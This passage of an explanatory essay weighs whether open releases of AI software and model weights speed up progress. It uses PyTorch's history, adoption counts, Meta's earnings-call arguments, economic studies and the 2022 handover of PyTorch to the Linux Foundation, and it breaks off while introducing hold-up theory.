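# Do open releases speed up AI progress? PyTorch, open-weight models and the evidence

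## The claim that open releases speed up everyone's progress

An open release is the publication of AI software or a trained AI model in a form that outsiders can download, run and change. Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, a free software library developed at Facebook (now Meta). Since 2023, Meta and several Chinese companies have also given away trained language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Supporters defend open releases for reasons that include competition, security and the danger of a few companies controlling a powerful technology. They also argue that when a firm gives its work away, it gets back an improved version, and so does everyone else, so the whole field advances faster than it would if each firm kept its work to itself.

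People who make this argument usually cite a precedent. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a policy letter with 25 signatories including Microsoft and Meta, begins its case for downloadable models with the open-source programmers of the 1980s and the software that now supports most of the internet. Within AI, the usual precedent is PyTorch, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited it most publicly.

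### What a developer can share

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training means feeding the network examples and making small changes to those numbers until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion of them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A deep-learning library such as PyTorch, by contrast, is ordinary software for defining, training and running networks. It contains the routines that adjust the weights, but not the trained weights of any particular network.

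A library is open if anyone may read, use, edit and share its source code. A model is harder to classify because it has three components: the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James sorts models by which of these outsiders can get.

- With a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, outsiders get none of them and can use the model only through its developer's services.
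- With an open-weight model they get the weights. They can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, but they cannot see what it learned from.
- An open-source model comes with the training code as well, plus either the data or a detailed account of how the developers built it. Only then do users have all four of the traditional software freedoms: to use, study, modify and share without asking permission.

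Steen-James illustrates the value of the extra access with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

Hardly any well-known release meets the Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" models and found none that came with the information about training data that the Initiative asks for. Llama, Meta's family of language models, doesn't meet the definition either, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. When Zuckerberg calls Llama open source, he means that people can download the weights.

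Open models also differ in their licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped to build Olmo, mainly distinguishes permissive licences, which let anyone modify and resell a model, from custom licences with conditions attached. Muse Spark Open has a custom licence, under which services that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta once they pass 20 million dollars.

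### The chain of steps

Written out in full, the argument about speed has six steps.

1. A firm releases a tool or model that it built for its own purposes.
2. Outsiders adopt it.
3. Some of them improve it, by fixing errors, say, or making it run on cheaper hardware. Economists call new work of this kind follow-on innovation.
4. The improvements become available to everyone, including the firm that started. This is a spillover, a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the work.
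5. With enough users the release becomes a standard, so that one group's new work fits everybody else's systems.
6. Later projects start from a better base and cost less.

Zuckerberg made most of this case to investors, who had reason to ask why Meta would spend heavily on a model and then give it away. On the April 2023 earnings call (Rev, *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023), a Barclays analyst asked what business might come out of open models. Zuckerberg pointed to PyTorch, which he said had "generally become the standard in the industry". Because outside developers now worked with the same tools as Meta's own engineers, he said, "when they create some innovation, we can easily integrate it". Earlier on the call, he had explained that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a reason to keep their infrastructure software private because they sell cloud computing. Meta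 does not, so it gains when the industry standardizes on its tools and other people improve them.

Three months later Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Zuckerberg named PyTorch first among the precedents. By then he also had an example of step 3 from a language model. Outsiders had made the first LLaMA cheaper to run, partly through quantization, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision to save memory. Because Meta was spending so much on AI hardware, he hoped for "quite a big savings" from such work.

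He made the comparison more explicit in 2024. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), he grouped Llama and PyTorch as "general infrastructure" that Meta gives away while keeping its products proprietary. He said that in return Meta got safer and more efficient software, easier integration once others had standardised on its tools, and an advantage in recruiting. That July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he credited PyTorch and React, a Meta library for building web pages, with "real benefits for us" and said of Llama, "I expect it will work here too". He described step 6 most concretely in January 2025, in remarks that appear in Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. He said wider use of Llama would lead chip makers and software platforms to optimise for it, which would lower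 the cost of running it.

Zuckerberg said that openness had "unlocked a lot of innovation across the industry", but the benefits he described in any detail were lower costs, easier integration and better recruits for Meta. Meta could gain all of these without the field as a whole moving any faster. Manohar Paluri, then a Meta vice president, made a stronger claim about the whole field at a Fortune conference in December 2024, when he said that progress in AI over the coming decades "will only happen if we go the open route". Zuckerberg's remarks about PyTorch on an earnings call are not enough to support that claim.

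The precedent of a software library may not carry over fully to model weights. Someone who fixes a fault in PyTorch can submit the change, and once the maintainers accept it, every user has it in the next version. A fine-tuned copy of Llama is a separate file of numbers, and Meta has no routine way to merge thousands of such copies into the original. Meta can still adopt techniques that others develop, which is probably why Zuckerberg's own example was quantization. Permissive licences also allow a company to improve a model and keep the result private, whereas the older "copyleft" licences require modified versions to stay free. Step 4 therefore depends on what adopters choose to do, and it needs separate evidence in each case.

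### Four things "faster progress" can mean

When people say that an open release sped up progress, they may mean any of four effects, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Activity, such as downloads, papers, code contributions and derivative models, is the easiest sign of progress to count. It is also the least informative, because a thousand fine-tuned copies of one model may contain only one useful idea, or none. Wider use can be a gain even if the best model is no better. For example, a hospital may be able to run an open model on its own servers when it could not have used a closed one. Much of the July 2026 letter is about this kind of gain, such as spreading AI into factories, farms and classrooms.

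The remaining two concern the technology itself. A release can raise its level once, or it can speed up the rate at which the frontier, the best capability any model has reached, keeps advancing. Suppose the length of the tasks the best models can finish doubles every six months. A release that multiplies that length by 1.5 once puts the field three and a half months ahead of where it would have been, and that lead is the same ten years later. If a release instead shortens the doubling time from six months to five, the tasks are only 1.3 times as long after one year as they would otherwise have been, which is less than the one-time gain of 1.5, but four times as long after five years. Anyone who measures for only a year or two can easily mistake one effect for the other.

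Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models covers both level and rate. Using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the gap in level is a factor of $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$. Mozilla also estimates a difference in rate, with open models' task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months. But open models could catch up in this way even if the frontier were moving at exactly the speed it would have had if nobody had ever released a model's weights.

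### Compared with what?

In all four senses, the claim compares the world after a release with a world in which the release never happened, which nobody can observe. Adoption figures alone don't show how much the two worlds differ. Without PyTorch, researchers would have used another library, most likely Google's TensorFlow, so PyTorch's contribution is what they gained by using PyTorch instead.

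Zuckerberg made the same point about Llama in February 2024, when one of the reasons he gave investors for releasing it openly was that "there will be other open source models available anyway". This reassures shareholders that Meta gives little away, but it weakens the argument about collective progress. If other firms would have released similar models, Llama gave the field only a head start or some extra quality. Rivals can also learn something from closed models by training their own models on the outputs, a technique called distillation. Zuckerberg defended this practice in an August 2026 essay that was otherwise about the danger of concentrated control, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (reported in Chan (2026), *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

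Economists have a standard method for estimating what would have happened anyway, difference-in-differences. They take a group that a change affected and a similar group that it did not, and compare how much each one moved over the same period. Imagine a company that opens its software tools in one research area and keeps comparable tools closed in another. The numbers of papers per year, invented for the purpose, are these:

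| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with opened tools | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Area with closed tools | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +40 |

The opened area gained 80 papers after the release, but the closed area gained 40 without one, so some of the opened area's growth would have happened anyway. If the opened area would also have gained 40 without the release, it would have reached 140, and the release accounts for the other 40 papers rather than the 80 that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to it.

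The method assumes that the two areas would have moved in parallel without the release. Researchers can't prove this, but they can make it more plausible by showing that the areas moved in parallel in earlier years. The estimate also depends on how they define "parallel". The closed area grew by 50 percent. If the opened area would have grown by the same percentage rather than the same number, it would have reached 150, and the estimate drops to 30.

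Researchers can also move between areas. Suppose 15 of the papers in the opened area came from people who left the closed one to use the new tools. Without the release, the closed area would have produced 135 papers, a rise of 55, and the opened area, rising by the same amount, would have produced 155. That makes 290 papers in total, compared with the 300 that appeared, so the true gain for science as a whole is 10 papers rather than the 40 shown in the table. This is a serious problem for any claim about a whole field, because a popular release is likely to draw people away from other work. PyTorch's effect is also hard to measure because anyone with an internet connection could download it, which leaves hardly any unaffected group for comparison.

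Some critics hold that closed investment drives the frontier. They point to the data centres that developers have announced, worth hundreds of billions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, who complains that small innovations on small models now "have no relevance or impact". Others think that openness mainly serves the sponsor, since a company profits when what its products depend on becomes cheap. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described Llama 3.1 as an effort to shape the industry in Meta's favour. A third group accepts that open releases speed up AI and objects to them for that reason, because capabilities are already improving faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks.

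## How PyTorch became the standard deep-learning library

When Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017, researchers could already choose among more than half a dozen free deep-learning libraries. Two years later it was the most common choice at the leading AI conferences. Zuckerberg's precedent did succeed, but nearly all the libraries PyTorch displaced were also open source. Being open therefore can't be what set PyTorch apart from them, and any help from openness must have come in some other way.

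### From Theano to PyTorch

Academic groups wrote most of the early libraries. Theano came from the University of Montreal. Caffe, released in 2014, specialised in image recognition. Torch dated from 2002, and users of its best-known version, Torch7, had to program in Lua, a small language that few scientists knew.

Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. It grew out of DistBelief, an internal system Google had built starting in 2011. In *Engineering value*, the economist Daniel Rock (2022) describes TensorFlow as simpler and more stable than the popular libraries of the time. Within weeks it was among the most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. The same year, Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, released Chainer, which had fewer users but a more original design.

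PyTorch began as a rewrite of Torch7. In *PyTorch's design origins* (2023), Soumith Chintala, who had maintained Torch7 and went on to lead PyTorch, dates the groundwork to early 2016. Facebook's research lab then had about three people working on Torch. Adam Paszke, a student, wrote to ask about internships, and Chintala invited him to build the next version.

PyTorch had little money at first. Chintala (2022) recalls in *Decisions and Pivots* that Paszke and three undergraduate friends wrote its first code for training across several machines as a class project. In 2018 PyTorch merged with Caffe2, Facebook's library for running trained models in products. The merger brought a larger team and steadier funding, but from then on outside contributors needed a Facebook engineer to complete their changes. Facebook also moved its own products to PyTorch. A little more than a year into that move,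 93 percent of the new models Facebook trained to analyse content used PyTorch, according to Meta's *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook*. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, transferred the project to an independent foundation (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, 2022).

By 2026 few of the early rivals were left. Theano's development had stopped by 2017, and Preferred Networks had given up Chainer and joined the PyTorch project. TensorFlow remains strong on phones and in web browsers, but Google has shifted its new investment to JAX, according to Uvik's *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2026*, an article by a software vendor. JAX, which dates from 2018, is also open source. PyTorch has become expensive to maintain. Automatically testing changes costs more than 1.5 million dollars a month, according to the head of the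 PyTorch Foundation's technical council in the foundation's review of the previous year (2026).

### Automatic differentiation

To train a network, a library must calculate how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Automatic differentiation calculates all of these rates of change, called derivatives, in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Estimating them by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a network with a million weights.

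Suppose a program has a single weight, $w = 2$. It starts from the input 3 and keeps multiplying by $w$ until the result is at least 20, so it computes 6, 12 and 24. The output is $3w^3$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is $9w^2 = 36$. The library finds the derivative without this formula by recording each multiplication as the program runs and then working backward through the record. At each step it uses the fact that $a \times w$ changes by $a$ for each unit of change in $w$, and by $w$ for each unit of change in $a$.

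1. The last multiplication was $12 \times w$. A change in $w$ at this point alters the output at a rate of 12.
2. The one before it was $6 \times w$. A change in $w$ here alters the result at a rate of 6, and the last multiplication doubles the effect, which makes 12.
3. The first was $3 \times w$. The rate is 3, and two later doublings make it 12 again.

The contributions add up to 36. PyTorch trains networks with billions of weights by the same procedure, with matrices in place of single numbers.

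Programmers call the record of operations a computational graph. In this example, the graph's length depends on the input. If the program starts from 12 instead of 3, it multiplies only once, and the derivative is 12. The graph's length also depended on the input in the networks that researchers used for text in the mid-2010s, because those networks took one step for each word of a sentence.

### One loop, written two ways

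Caffe, Theano and the first version of TensorFlow required the programmer to lay out the whole graph before any number went through it. Tokui, Okuta and colleagues (2019), in *Chainer*, call this "define-and-run". In TensorFlow 1 the multiplying program looks like this:

```python
w = tf.Variable(2.0)
start = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, shape=[])
result = tf.while_loop(lambda x: x < 20.0,   # when to continue
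                       lambda x: x * w,      # what to do each time
                       [start])
slope = tf.gradients(result, w)

with tf.Session() as session:
    session.run(tf.global_variables_initializer())
    print(session.run(slope, {start: 3.0}))  # 36
```

An ordinary Python loop won't work here because the graph has to be built before anyone supplies the input, and the number of multiplications depends on that input. The programmer instead writes the stopping rule and the repeated step as two small functions. TensorFlow calls each function once to create parts of the graph, and its own engine runs the loop when the session runs. If the programmer adds a print statement to the repeated step to look for a mistake, it prints a single line describing a piece of the graph, without the values 6, 12 and 24.

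In PyTorch the same program is:

```python
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
x = torch.tensor(3.0)
while x < 20:
    x = x * w
x.backward()
print(w.grad)                                # 36
```

This loop is plain Python. PyTorch runs each multiplication immediately and adds it to the record. The call to `backward()` then runs the backward pass. A print statement inside the loop shows 6, 12 and 24, and Python's standard debugging tools work too. Tokui and colleagues call this style "define-by-run"; others call it eager execution.

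When a graph is fixed in advance, the whole computation is known before it runs, so the library can plan memory use, combine operations and save the result in a form that runs on a phone without Python. The PyTorch team deliberately gave up some of these advantages. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) includes in its design principles that a 10 percent loss of speed is acceptable in return for a much simpler tool, but a 100 percent loss is not. The paper also compares PyTorch's speed with that of five other libraries on six standard networks. PyTorch was the fastest on three of them. Its worst result was on MobileNet, a small image network, where it processed 463 images a second, 17 percent fewer than the fastest library's 557.

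The penalty was small partly because all of these libraries passed most of the heavy arithmetic to the same proprietary Nvidia routines, cuDNN and cuBLAS. Python also queued work fast enough to keep the graphics chip busy. In one of the team's traces, the chip took about three times as long to run the operations as the main processor took to queue them.

### What PyTorch took from other libraries

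PyTorch drew its style from earlier libraries. Two months after the release, Chintala wrote in the project's forum thread *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers* that the design was "initially seeded from three libraries": torch-autograd, Chainer and the neural-network package of Torch7.

The PyTorch team copied Torch7's fast low-level routines. Torch7's contributors, some of whom worked outside Facebook, had spent late 2015 and early 2016 separating these routines from the Lua language so that other programs could use them. The PyTorch team also translated Torch7's network package into Python so that existing users could bring their saved models to PyTorch.

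PyTorch also took ideas from Chainer and torch-autograd, though Chintala says the team wrote the new design from scratch. Chainer had introduced define-by-run and a way to build a network from reusable objects. Alex Wiltschko and Clément Farabet had modelled torch-autograd on autograd, an earlier Python library by Dougal Maclaurin, Matt Johnson and others. Facebook's engineers called their own component "autograd" because they thought it was the generic term, and later apologised to Johnson's group.

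Other libraries soon borrowed ideas from PyTorch in turn. Chainer's second version adopted PyTorch's simpler method of declaring a network's layers and a check that catches values overwritten in the middle of a calculation. Maclaurin and Johnson went on to create JAX. In 2019 Google made eager execution the default in TensorFlow 2.

This exchange is the best evidence in PyTorch's history that openness helps a field, and it closely fits steps 3 and 4 of the argument. But much of it happened before Facebook released PyTorch, when Facebook was benefiting from other people's open work. Not all of the exchange depended on open code, either. The team needed permission to copy and change the Torch7 routines, but it could have learned Chainer's ideas from papers and conversation. It did learn some that way, as Chintala was friendly with Chainer's developers and visited them in Japan. A well-written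 paper about a closed library might have explained define-by-run just as well, though it would not have supplied the thousands of lines of tested code.

### Counting the users

The most careful early count is in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, written for The Gradient (2019) by Horace He, then a student at Cornell. His program collected every paper from the major conferences over several years and searched each for "PyTorch" and "TensorFlow". He left out papers that named both libraries, and papers with an author at Google or Facebook, who might have had little choice about which library to use. The shares below are calculated from his published counts.

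| Conference (field) | PyTorch papers, 2018 → 2019 | TensorFlow papers, 2018 → 2019 | PyTorch share, 2018 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 82 → 280 | 116 → 125 | 41% → 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 12 → 66 | 34 → 21 | 26% → 76% |
| ACL (language) | 26 → 103 | 34 → 33 | 43% → 76% |
| ICLR (general) | 24 → 70 | 54 → 53 | 31% → 57% |
| ICML (general) | 23 → 69 | 40 → 53 | 37% → 57% |

In the table, the number of TensorFlow papers across the five conferences hardly changed, from 278 to 285, while the number of PyTorch papers rose from 167 to 588. This differs slightly from the article's account of researchers "abandoning TensorFlow" for PyTorch. PyTorch accounted for nearly all of the growth, some of which probably came from newcomers and people leaving older libraries. Mentions are also an imperfect measure of use. Paszke and colleagues found 296 submissions to ICLR 2019 that mentioned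 PyTorch, four times the figure in the table, because they counted submissions and Horace He counted published papers.

Later figures come with less explanation. People often say that almost 70 percent of research papers with published code use PyTorch. PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML* (2024) gives the share of AI research implementations as "over 70%" and credits the Linux Foundation's annual report, but doesn't explain the method. It also cites a Linux Foundation report that put PyTorch's adoption in model training at 63 percent. Meta (2025) repeated both numbers the following August without a new count. Papers With Code, which matched papers to their code, would have been the natural place to update the figure, but it closed in July 2025, as Coursera notes.

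The best recent measure of which library people use is probably *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), because it counted the libraries loaded in code that people wrote on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. TensorFlow leads over the site's whole history, but PyTorch has been ahead since late 2023. Kaggle's users include many students and hobbyists, so the count is weak evidence about large laboratories. In a marketing survey by IT Brand Pulse, *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), respondents put TensorFlow narrowly first as a brand and chose PyTorch as the leader in innovation. The survey measured reputation, which tends to change more slowly than practice.

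### Why PyTorch won

Since all the main contenders were open, ease of use is the obvious explanation for PyTorch's popularity among researchers. Horace He lists simplicity first among their reasons, and adds that Google kept changing the recommended way to write a TensorFlow program. A researcher who tries a new idea each week gains more from quick debugging than from a program that runs 10 percent faster. Companies had the opposite priorities, and in 2019 they still preferred TensorFlow, which could run without Python and on phones. TensorFlow also led PyTorch in new job advertisements that year, by 1,541 to 1,437.

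But Chainer had the same style of programming almost two years before PyTorch, and it did not become the standard. Paszke and colleagues say that Chainer sacrificed speed. In their tests, it processed images half as fast as PyTorch on AlexNet, an older network, but it was the fastest library tested on ResNet-50. Something besides design and speed must have helped PyTorch, which inherited Torch7's users and came from a famous laboratory.

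PyTorch also had attentive maintainers. For its first year the team concentrated on researchers and tried to fix every problem users reported on GitHub. Chintala remembers that when the number of open reports reached 150, he and two colleagues discussed how to get it back to zero. He credits much of PyTorch's later success in research to that first version and to the team's care not to break old programs. He concedes that the work of 2018 to 2020, which got PyTorch into products, did not improve researchers' daily work nearly as much as the first version had. If so, PyTorch mostly gave research a one-time gain in convenience rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

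TensorFlow was released fourteen months before PyTorch, and this head start protected it in industry for some years. But PyTorch arrived as many researchers were moving from fixed-size images to text and game-playing, where the number of steps in a network often varied and fixed graphs were most awkward to use.

Once PyTorch had a majority, it benefited from network effects, meaning that it became more useful to each person as more people used it. A researcher who chose PyTorch in 2019 could find more published code to build on and more colleagues who could read the result. TensorFlow 2 provides a rough test of how much this mattered, because it removed the most visible difference between the libraries. Horace He predicted that researchers would be slow to return to TensorFlow even if the two became equally good, and later figures are consistent with his prediction. However, he also reported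 that TensorFlow's eager mode was slow and used too much memory, which could also explain why researchers stayed with PyTorch.

Google promoted TensorFlow partly to sell its cloud services, which gave competitors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia another good reason to support PyTorch, the one serious alternative. Openness probably did matter here, because building on a library that Facebook could withdraw or start charging for would have been riskier for those firms.

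So the most plausible account is that ease of use and good support attracted the first researchers to PyTorch, and network effects kept them. Openness looks more like a requirement for competing than the reason PyTorch won. By 2017 a closed library might have had no chance with academics, but that is a guess that was never tested.

### The missing closed rival

Matlab, a commercial package for scientific computing that has had a neural-network toolbox since 1992, comes closest to a closed competitor. Paszke and colleagues describe how scientists moved from it to open-source Python software over the following decades. The move fits the idea that open tools win, but Python was also free of charge and useful for many other jobs, so it is hard to say how much the right to read and change the source code mattered.

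Nobody outside Google could use DistBelief. Its successor, TensorFlow, spread across the world within weeks, but Google had changed the design as well as the licence. Murray, Steiner and colleagues (2016) explain in *TensorFlow* that the new system represented whole computations as graphs and gave programmers control over matters that earlier designs had fixed. DistBelief also shows that a closed tool can still get feedback. In Google's white paper on the release, *TensorFlow* (2016), the team thanks "hundreds of DistBelief and TensorFlow users within Google" for improving the system. A company with hundreds of expert in-house users has less to gain from outsiders than a lab with three people working on Torch.

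Microsoft first offered CNTK in 2015 for academic use only, then moved it to a permissive licence in January 2016. The software stayed largely the same, so the change would be a better test of the licence's effect if TensorFlow, a strong new competitor, had not come out more than two months earlier. CNTK never attracted many researchers under either licence, so an open licence was evidently not enough to draw them.

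### What TensorFlow's release was worth to other firms

Rock comes closest to a controlled estimate of how an open deep-learning library benefited anyone other than its owner. He used LinkedIn profiles, with more than 180 million job records, to measure the AI skills of each listed company's employees. Because Google's decision to open-source TensorFlow surprised most observers, he treated it as a natural experiment and used difference-in-differences to compare the market value of firms with more and fewer AI skills.

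He expected a difference because a free library makes deep learning easier to learn. In a simplified form of his model, learning it costs a worker of ability $\theta$ the amount $k/\theta$, where $k$ is the general difficulty of the skill. If the wage is $w_1$ with the skill and $w_0$ without it, the worker learns it only when

$$w_1 - w_0 > \frac{k}{\theta}.$$

TensorFlow lowered $k$, so the condition now held for people of lower ability, and employers could expect a larger supply of engineers at lower pay. Suppose a firm has already built a system that needs ten such engineers, and investors expected it to pay each one 300,000 dollars a year. If the expected salary falls to 250,000 dollars, the system is worth 500,000 dollars a year more to the firm, even though it works no better, while a firm that has built nothing has no such gain.

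Rock found that AI skills listed on LinkedIn rose quickly after the release. Among firms that already had assets suited to AI, each additional 1 percent of AI skills was associated with a rise in market value of about 11 million dollars. Because he found no matching rise in productivity, he attributes the gain to cheaper talent. He saw no similar jump when he repeated the test with several related technical skills.

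That last check makes a general boom in technology shares an unlikely explanation, but it is less effective at ruling out a boom in AI specifically. Interest in deep learning was growing quickly in 2015 and 2016, and investors might have valued firms with AI staff more highly even if Google had kept TensorFlow private.

If the estimate is right, it is evidence of a spillover, since firms that paid nothing for TensorFlow became more valuable because of it. Part of that gain, however, would have come out of the salaries of people who already had the skill. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can rise without anyone making a discovery sooner. The larger supply of trained people is the more promising link to progress, but Rock did not try to measure what those people went on to invent.

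The study also suggests that one reason Google released TensorFlow was to hire people who already knew its tools. Outsiders had earlier made open versions of MapReduce, Google's system for processing large amounts of data, but engineers who knew those versions had not learned the system Google used internally. Zuckerberg later claimed the same hiring benefit for PyTorch.

### The cost of a standard

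When a whole field uses one set of tools, work that suits those tools becomes easier than work that doesn't. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that this has repeatedly decided which research ideas succeed, whatever their merits. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix arithmetic. The approach took off only after people repurposed graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processors and four graphics chips.

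Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, which were built for logical rules, and anyone who wanted to try a neural network usually had to write it in a lower-level language such as C++. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed dominant for so long partly because it was easier to program.

Hooker worries that neural networks now have the same unearned advantage. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, which manufacturers have optimised for other operations. Horace He mentions an estimate that the available versions were a hundred times slower than they could have been. Few researchers will persist with an idea that takes a hundred times as long to test, so the field may never learn whether it was any good.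 Hooker accepts that nobody can rerun history on different hardware to find out.

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how firmly the libraries are tied to particular chips. For each library, they chose the 20 most-used functions and a random selection of the rest, about 65 in all. They ran the library's own tests for each function on an Nvidia graphics chip and on a TPU, a chip that Google designs for neural networks.

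| Library | Failed partly or fully on the Nvidia chip | Failed partly or fully on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81 percent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function slowed from a fraction of a millisecond to almost a second. JAX worked on both chips, but 92 percent of its functions were faster on the TPU, for which Google had designed it. In practice, choosing PyTorch meant choosing Nvidia too, even though PyTorch's licence allowed anyone to adapt the code to any chip.

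PyTorch's position as the standard also influenced which mathematical methods people tried. Its backward pass is efficient for ordinary derivatives but much less so for derivatives of derivatives, which some training methods need. JAX handles both, which helped it gain users when PyTorch was already dominant. PyTorch's developers have since built prototypes with similar features, so competition from a second open library has partly fixed the problem.

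Hooker's argument would apply equally to a closed standard, which would be harder to escape. Because PyTorch is open, a chip maker whose product it supports poorly can write the missing code itself. Mince and colleagues tested a version from 2022, and a good deal of this coding work has been done since. The PyTorch Foundation now has a working group that helps companies connect new chips to PyTorch, and Meta's product director for PyTorch names TPUs among the hardware it should fully support.

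## Meta gives up control of PyTorch, 2022

The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts that working group, dates from September 2022. Meta, which had directed PyTorch until then, handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software such as the Linux operating system. Anyone could already use and change PyTorch for free, and the licence stayed the same. The transfer moved control rights, meaning the power to decide a technology's future direction. That makes it a useful test of step 4 in the argument for open releases, in which improvements flow back to everyone. If other firms had been holding back because Meta was in charge, they should have contributed more after the transfer.

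### How Meta ran the project

Before the move, PyTorch had maintainers but no board. Under its published rules at the time, influence over the project's direction came from contributing code, and a company could not buy it. In practice, Facebook still had most of the influence. All four listed core maintainers, who made the final decisions on large changes, had worked on PyTorch as Facebook engineers.

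Outside contributors also still needed a Facebook engineer to complete their changes. Edward Yang, one of the four, explains why in *The PyTorch open source process* (2021). Facebook ran its products on the very latest version of PyTorch, and a program kept Facebook's private copy of the code in step with the public copy on GitHub. A change to one therefore changed the other, and the last step of making a change ran on Facebook's internal infrastructure. This system spared Facebook the periodic "mega-imports" it had once used to bring outside work into its own systems. An improvement by an Nvidia engineer reached Facebook's code as soon as it reached anyone else's, a literal case of the easy integration that Zuckerberg described to investors.

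Meta had begun to relax this arrangement before the transfer. *Add GitHub merge rules*, a PyTorch change apparently from early 2022, lists a few folders where engineers could merge code on GitHub first and Meta would copy it in afterwards. Another change, *Add linalg related changes to merge rules*, let specialists at Quansight, a data-science company, approve some of the linear-algebra code.

### What moved and what stayed

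Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) names the six companies on the first governing board: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The board took charge of business matters such as marketing, conferences and training. In its own announcement, PyTorch (2022) said it moved to the foundation because many companies had by then built teams and products around the library and the project needed to serve all of them.

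The code, the licence and the rules for contributors did not change. The maintainers still made the technical decisions. They hold their posts as individuals, so no company has a reserved place among them. After the move, PyTorch listed the same four core maintainers plus Nikita Shulga, another Meta engineer. PyTorch's new rules kept the old statement that only Facebook employees could trigger the last step of a change. The merge rules had made that statement partly out of date, but undoing a completed change still required a Meta employee, according to PyTorch's *Bot commands*, an undated help page.

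The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* reproduces the charter that sets out the board's powers, as amended in January 2026. A top-tier member pays 350,000 dollars a year and gets one vote. The charter excludes the board from technical management and from decisions about the licence, but four-fifths of the board can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer. Meta has a single vote, so it can neither force nor block a removal alone. Meta therefore gave up some real control, but much less than the phrase "gives up control" suggests, and its engineers went on making most of the daily decisions.

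### Who wrote the code

Meta credited open collaboration for PyTorch's success in its announcement and mentioned some 2,400 contributors. In *Igniting Innovation* (2025), Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School report who did the work. The table gives their totals for the project's whole history up to 2024. A commit is a recorded set of changes to the code, and an issue is a bug report or request.

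| Employer | People who committed | Commits | Share of commits | Commits per person | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,942 | 88,001 | 71% | 45 | 53% |
| Other companies | 734 | 22,221 | 18% | 30 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 3,640 | 13,759 | 11% | 4 | 32% |

More than half of the people who ever changed PyTorch's code are in the bottom row, but they made only a ninth of the commits. People outside Meta and the other identified companies did more to find faults than to fix them. Almost 21,000 of them filed issues, which are useful to maintainers when they reveal a fault. But most of the programming was paid work, and Meta paid for most of it.

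The shares are approximate. Yue and Nagle counted anyone who had ever worked at Meta as a Meta contributor, which makes Meta's share too high, but Meta engineers who used a private email address may appear in the bottom row. Yang's 2021 article gives an outside share of 40 percent but doesn't make clear which contributors that includes.

The firms that contributed the most code to PyTorch were rarely its best-known users, and a firm can depend heavily on an open library while contributing almost nothing to it. Between April 2020 and September 2023, Meta made 52,851 commits, Nvidia made 4,028, and Quansight made 3,703 with only 22 people. OpenAI, which had built its research on PyTorch, made 41, and Hugging Face, whose popular model library runs on PyTorch, made 12. These counts understate what OpenAI and Hugging Face gave back, because both also published separate software that PyTorch users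 rely on, including OpenAI's Triton compiler.

### Why a firm might hold back

Yue and Nagle explain some of this restraint with an economic idea called hold-up, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and in 1990. The idea is that a firm invests less in a joint project when someone else can later stop the firm from benefiting.

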